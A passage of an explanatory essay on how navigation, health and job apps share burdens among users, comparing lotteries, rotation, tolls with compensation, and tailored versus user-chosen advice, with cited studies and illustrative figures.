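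They also have a reason to disobey. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) describes systems of private recommendations in which nobody gains by ignoring their own if everyone else follows theirs. Advice to split evenly between two identical roads has this property, since a driver who switches makes their own trip slightly longer. The freeway advice lacks it because a driver who ignores it saves 29 minutes, so the app's owner would be tempted to hide the bridge from half the users.

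Google has tried a mild form of this coordination. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports that Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each of ten American cities, on alternating days over six months, changing the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the congested stretches and by about 0.35% on all the roads affected, so people who don't use the app benefited too.

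The obvious objection is in the headline of Smith's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026). Google says that the alternative routes took a similar time, so most of the diverted drivers probably lost little. But people generally assume that a navigation app is giving them their fastest route. Google could have told drivers that it sometimes avoids crowded roads for everyone's benefit, and let them refuse. That would have avoided misleading anyone, though it might have lost some of the 2%.

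One way to share the burden openly is a **lottery**. In the bridge example, the app would randomly assign 50 of the 100 drivers to the freeway each morning. Everyone can expect to average 45 minutes, and the app needn't keep any records. But over 20 working days, about six drivers will get the freeway 14 times or more.

**Rotation** avoids such bad luck by giving everyone ten days on each road. The app has to record which road each driver took, and drivers need a way to swap when they are in a hurry. People sometimes learn to rotate without help. In experiments from *How individuals learn to take turns*, pairs of players repeatedly chose between a fast road and a side road. Many learned to alternate, but 7 of the 24 pairs never did so reliably.

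**Compensation** deals with disobedience as well. Suppose drivers pay a toll on the bridge that is worth 30 minutes of their time, and the city divides the money equally among all 100. Each receives the equivalent of 15 minutes, so the cost of a trip is

$$30+30-15=45\ \text{(bridge)},\qquad 60-15=45\ \text{(freeway)}.$$

Nobody gains by switching, and the owner doesn't need to hide anything. This works neatly because every driver in the example values time equally. In reality, a rich driver could pay the bridge toll every day, and *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) notes that people often object to road pricing for this reason. Sharing out the toll money helps because it pays poorer drivers who take the freeway, but it doesn't help someone who can't afford the toll on the day she has to be on time.

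A lottery or rotation seems good enough when the burden is a few minutes, and compensation seems better when the burden is large. Under all three, some people should be exempt from the burden. An electricity company can reward customers for running their washing machines at night, but it should not ask someone to wait until night to use a breathing machine.

Owners can also ask people to accept a burden for others' sake. Tran, Polat-Erdeniz and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, had 158 people, mostly students in Austria, rank messages that encouraged more responsible purchases. For cars and food, participants found appeals to expert opinion most persuasive and claims about most customers' behavior least persuasive. The study did not measure whether the messages changed what people bought, but it suggests that an owner could start by offering good evidence.

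An owner should check who bears the burdens, however it shares them out. In some of the road games run by Ezaki and colleagues, five people shared the roads with 15 AI agents. The average trip took 71 minutes, much less than when all the drivers were agents. But the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. If those agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have had the slower trips and left the faster road to everyone else.

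### Whether tailored advice removes the dilemma

Tailoring seems to solve the health app's problem, because giving each user the plan they can keep to produces 2,110 successes, far more than either plan alone. Dove and colleagues imagine an app that starts with data from other users and gradually adapts to each person's responses. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that learn how likely someone is to follow advice and give it only when it matters most.

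To do this, the app has to track when a user drinks, skips a run or gives up. The company could then use the same data to sell her things when her willpower fails.

The app will also make mistakes. Suppose it guesses correctly for 80% of the 9,000 users who could keep to at least one plan, and gives the rest the wrong one. The total falls to 1,735, which is still higher than if everyone got the same plan. But 300 people who could have kept to the strict plan get the mild one, and their chance of success drops from 90% to 10%. If shift workers often give up, the app may never offer the strict plan to a nurse who works nights and would have kept to it, so it would never collect the data that could reveal the mistake. She would get worse advice because of what other people did, much as travellers in the flight-booking tests got different advice because they sounded rich or poor.

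The app could instead show everyone both plans, with honest figures, and let them choose. People tend to overestimate themselves, so suppose a fifth of the 7,500 choose the strict plan and give up. The app would still produce 1,975 successes, and nobody who could manage the strict plan would miss out on it. These numbers are invented, and predicting which plan suits each person would work better if the predictions were accurate enough and people chose badly enough. But letting people choose requires much less personal data, and the app can offer the mild plan again to anyone who gives up.

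Tailoring advice to each person helps less with crowded roads and job markets. Altmann and colleagues warn that people with similar profiles receive similar advice, so personal recommendations can send them all after the same jobs. To prevent that, the system has to take into account the advice it gives everyone else, and some people will then get advice that isn't the best for them individually.

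The app could recommend the bridge to the drivers who need it most, but then every driver would have a reason to claim to be in a hurry, and checking those claims would mean asking who is on the way to a hospital or a job interview. The app could avoid those questions by giving each driver three urgent trips a month to use as they like.
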